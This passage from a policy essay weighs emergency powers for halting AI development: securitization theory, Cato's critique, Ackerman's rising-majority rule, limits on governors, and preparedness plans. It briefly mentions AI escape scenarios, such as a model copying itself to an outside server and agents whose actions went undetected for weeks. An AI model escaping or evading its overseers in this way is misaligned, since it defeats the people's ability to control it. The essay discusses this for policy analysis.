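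Some Republicans want to reverse the default. A bill that Sen. Rand Paul's office (2024) published would end an emergency unless Congress passed a resolution to renew it. A bill that Rep. Chip Roy's office (2026) drafted in June would also make emergencies depend on Congress's approval.

### Cato's reply to Sanders

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that Sanders didn't invoke any legal power, but thinks his language could still do harm. It argues that people have feared thinking machines since at least the 1950s, and that requiring the government's permission to innovate would rule out the best outcomes along with the worst. It compares this to keeping every ship in port for safety, which would have stopped anyone from crossing an ocean. It adds that AI already helps people respond to natural disasters and find cooling towers that may harbour Legionnaires' disease. Cato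 also fears that Sanders is raising a false alarm, and that people will be slower to respond to a real emergency, such as a widespread cyberattack.

Cato is right that "better safe than sorry" ignores the harm that caution can do, since delaying a cure for cancer by a year would also kill people. But Cato's examples are weak evidence against this bill, because software that finds cooling towers could presumably keep working while companies stopped developing more powerful models. The comparison to a captain leaving port is also weak, because the captain risks his own ship and Sanders is worried about a risk to everyone.

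### How an issue becomes an emergency

Sanders was trying to do what political scientists call "securitization". In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how a speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a nation, or of something else people value, and says that ordinary politics can't deal with it. The issue leaves normal politics only if the audience agrees and tolerates measures it would normally reject. Without that agreement, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

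Securitization theorists disagree about how much the words themselves accomplish. *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) describes a split between "philosophical" and "sociological" interpretations of the theory. Roughly, philosophical interpretations focus on what a speaker does by speaking, and sociological ones focus on the audience and the circumstances. A president's formal declaration fits the philosophical interpretation well, because saying the words changes the law. Sanders's speech fits the sociological one better, because its effect depends on whether other people accept it.

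Researchers have started to apply securitization theory to AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 speech acts to find out what drives securitization in the United States and how it affects policy. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that people will resist the securitization of kinds of AI they know from experience. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinner won't easily believe that it threatens the nation, but she has no experience of superintelligence that would make her doubt a frightening description of it.

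The US-China Commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" is a securitizing move in favour of racing. It presents America as under threat from the possibility that China will get AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says the narrative that a race is already under way has taken hold in the United States, so it seems that much of the audience has accepted the threat. But Congress hasn't accepted the proposed program, and the Genesis Mission is no substitute for it.

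Sanders's speech is a similar move in favour of a ban, but it presents the threat as one to all of humanity instead of one country. Buzan and Wæver later called claims on this scale "macro-securitisations", a term that *Existential security* (2023) applies to writing about existential risk. Many Americans also accept this threat. In a poll that Cato cites, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely. Congress hasn't accepted the proposed ban either.

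Neither move has fully succeeded, and both went through Congress, which is the normal political process. If Congress held hearings on Sanders's bill, amended it and passed it, and courts then reviewed it, the law would be drastic but made in the usual way. The Commission's programme would also need a vote, though it would then give the executive much more freedom to act alone.

Wæver generally preferred to return issues to normal politics, where people can bargain and disagree. This is a good default, but securitization theory offers no test for when to depart from it, because a warning can be a securitizing move whether or not the threat is real.

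### Thinking before the emergency

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry, in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), argues against the idea that people must stop thinking when they need to act fast. In her view, governments use this idea to persuade citizens to give up their say in decisions. She was mainly worried about nuclear weapons, which let one leader kill millions of people without consulting anyone.

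Scarry argues that people should think through emergencies in advance. A passer-by can give CPR within seconds because doctors worked out the method years ago and the passer-by has practised it on a dummy. She also discusses Canadian communities whose members agree beforehand how to help each other in a disaster, and Switzerland, which built fallout shelters for its whole population. She regards the constitutional rule that Congress must declare war as the same kind of preparation, since it settles, before anyone is frightened, who will deliberate.

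We can decide now who may order a data centre to shut down, how long the order lasts and who can overrule it, because these rules depend much less on exactly what goes wrong than a detailed drill does. CPR training works because hearts stop in much the same way every time. Nobody has seen an AI escape and take over, so a detailed drill for that might prepare people for the wrong disaster.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

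The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman designed such a rule after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposed that a president could use emergency powers alone only until Congress had time to meet and vote. After that, each renewal would last about two months and need a larger majority than the last. If every member votes, the numbers are:

| Period | Support needed | Senators (of 100) | Representatives (of 435) |
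|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | President alone | none | none |
| Next two months | Simple majority | 51 | 218 |
| Next two months | 60% | 60 | 261 |
| Next two months | 70% | 70 | 305 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 80 | 348 |

Suppose a president declares an AI emergency at the beginning of March and orders companies to stop large training runs. Under Ackerman's rule, he would need the votes of 80 senators to continue it by mid-September, so any 21 could end it. Under present law, Congress needs 67 senators to override his veto, so any 34 can keep the emergency going for as long as he wants. Ackerman's rule would equally constrain a president who used an emergency to take over the AI companies and race China.

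The rule has little effect in the first panic. Three days after the 2001 attacks, Congress authorised the use of force by 98 votes to none in the Senate and 420 to one in the House, both far above the 80% threshold. The rule starts to matter as people calm down and the opposition becomes more willing to dissent.

A more serious problem with AI is that the danger may grow while support for the emergency fades. If companies kept developing more capable models, 21 senators could end the halt just as it became most necessary. Ackerman's supporters can answer that Congress should address a lasting danger through ordinary law. This seems right for a pause of several years, since people should be able to amend and repeal such a policy. Emergency powers could cover the months Congress needs to pass the law.

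### Limits on governors

In October 2026, before Sanders's speech, the Cato Institute proposed limits on emergency powers over AI in the American states. State emergency laws are mostly meant for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but many cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares an emergency can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. A governor might use these powers to seize a data centre out of fear, or to suspend environmental rules out of impatience to build more data centres.

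Cato would first require objective findings, not just public anxiety or a company's internal warning that no outsider had examined. For example, a governor might need a technical body independent of the company involved to find that AI had disrupted the power grid. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence, and the law would exclude the most sweeping powers, such as commandeering property.

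COVID-19 led several states to limit governors' emergency powers. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, and legislatures in Kentucky and Ohio passed limits of their own. Cato complains that these reforms came after governors had already used the powers, which made the arguments needlessly partisan. It replies to the objection that emergencies require speed by saying that a governor could still act in the first hours.

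This reply is convincing, but the objective trigger has to be chosen carefully. If officials must wait until an AI has caused a blackout, they can't use the powers to prevent the first disaster, which may be the one that matters most. A repeated test result, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, could also serve as a trigger. But an independent body can confirm such a result only if the company lets it see the model and the evidence, and Anthropic's redactions in METR's study show how much a company can hold back.

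### Plans for an AI emergency

People can also prepare for an emergency without creating new powers. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the American government interview AI companies' employees regularly, place inspectors inside the companies, hold drills and set "triggers" for its emergency plans. It also proposed a new unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security officials.

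Wasil and colleagues based these ideas on three scenarios: an AI that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and users who get past a model's safeguards to make biological weapons. In the first, AI has already made a company's research two to three times faster, and a new model is raising this to ten times. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to call, so Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline with staff who understand AI. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work puts the company close to where this scenario starts. Companies have begun to let in outside evaluators, who resemble the proposed inspectors but don't work for the government.

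China has put AI into its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into four successive phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs of them, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

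These rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security breaches. Zhang and colleagues think the first two phases need the most work for catastrophic risks, and compare their proposal to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. Developers would have to say in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. American companies already publish similar policies, but a government could stop a company from rewriting its policy when a competitor catches up.

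California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These deadlines help only if the company has noticed the incident. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July.

### Whether prepared powers invite use

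In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing America's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson warned that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies", and *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) repeats his warning. A president with a special power over AI would have a reason to find an AI emergency, and a unit set up to detect emergencies might report them to justify its budget. The record since 1976 supports Jackson. Congress tried to control emergency powers that year by writing a procedure for them, and presidents have used it 91 times.

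Defenders of preparation can reply that emergency powers already exist. A president can choose from more than 130, and many governors could apply a law meant for floods to a data centre. If legislatures write no rules for AI, officials will improvise with these older powers, under fewer limits than Ackerman or Cato would set. Walzer also leaves the decision to leaders in office, so it matters what the law lets them do when they think they face a supreme emergency.

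Jackson's warning is a good reason not to give a president new powers to seize AI companies or halt their work unless those powers expire automatically. It is a much weaker argument against hotlines, drills and inspectors. A hotline operator has no power to seize anything, and an inspector who finds that a reported AI escape was a faulty test may prevent an emergency declaration.
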